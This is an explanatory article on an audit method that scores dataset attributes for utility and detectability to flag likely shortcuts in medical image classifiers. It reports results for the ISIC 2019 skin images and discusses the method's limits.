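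The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The program divides the images into several parts, trains a network on all but one, and predicts the attribute for the part left out. It repeats this until every image has a prediction, then calculates the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

For skin images, the program does this separately for benign and malignant lesions. Otherwise a network could guess the camera by recognising cancer. Teixeira and colleagues had the same problem with the sources of COVID-19 images.

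An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, and got these results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

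Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but gave no information about the diagnosis. Age was informative, but the network had trouble detecting it, perhaps partly because there were 18 narrow age groups to choose from. Year and the original file's height and width scored high on detectability and highest on utility. The program had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network must have recognised the original size from other traces. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

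In the two-camera example, a utility of 0.05 would mean that about 63% of lesions from one camera were malignant, compared with 37% from the other. To test the effect of such a cue, the researchers planted an easily visible mark in the images and varied how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on these images, then tested them on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched those found for the real attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the mark kept its usual relationship to the diagnosis.

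They present this as an approximate worst case. A new clinic is unlikely to reverse a cue completely, and a real cue may be harder to learn than a planted mark. But the test plants one mark at a time, and a classifier that combined several weak cues could lose more.

The audit also doesn't test any particular classifier. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reports from experiments with hundreds of trained networks that the scores reliably identified nearly invisible artifacts that had biased models. This supports using the scores as warnings, but researchers would still need something like the matching experiment on hips to find out whether one classifier depends on the camera. Drenkow and colleagues describe the results as hypotheses and say that an expert must decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw or a legitimate medical sign.

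Some news coverage suggests that the tool can detect more than this. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) says the tool searches for "hidden features" and gives the example of a clinic that put rulers in its skin photographs. The 2025 preprint's audit of skin images has no score for rulers. The tool can assess rulers only if someone has recorded which photographs contain them. The same is true of chest drains, although Drenkow and colleagues say their method would have detected the drains automatically.

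Gaps in the records also limit what the audit can detect, because the researchers left out every image with a missing attribute. If one clinic never recorded skin colour, the audit would exclude all its images and miss whatever made them different.

Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the main cue in the ISIC images was an unlabelled difference between cameras or procedures. The high scores for image height and width fit that suspicion, but image size is only a rough substitute for the camera. If two clinics used different lenses and lighting but saved images of the same size in the same years, this audit could miss a difference that a classifier might still detect.
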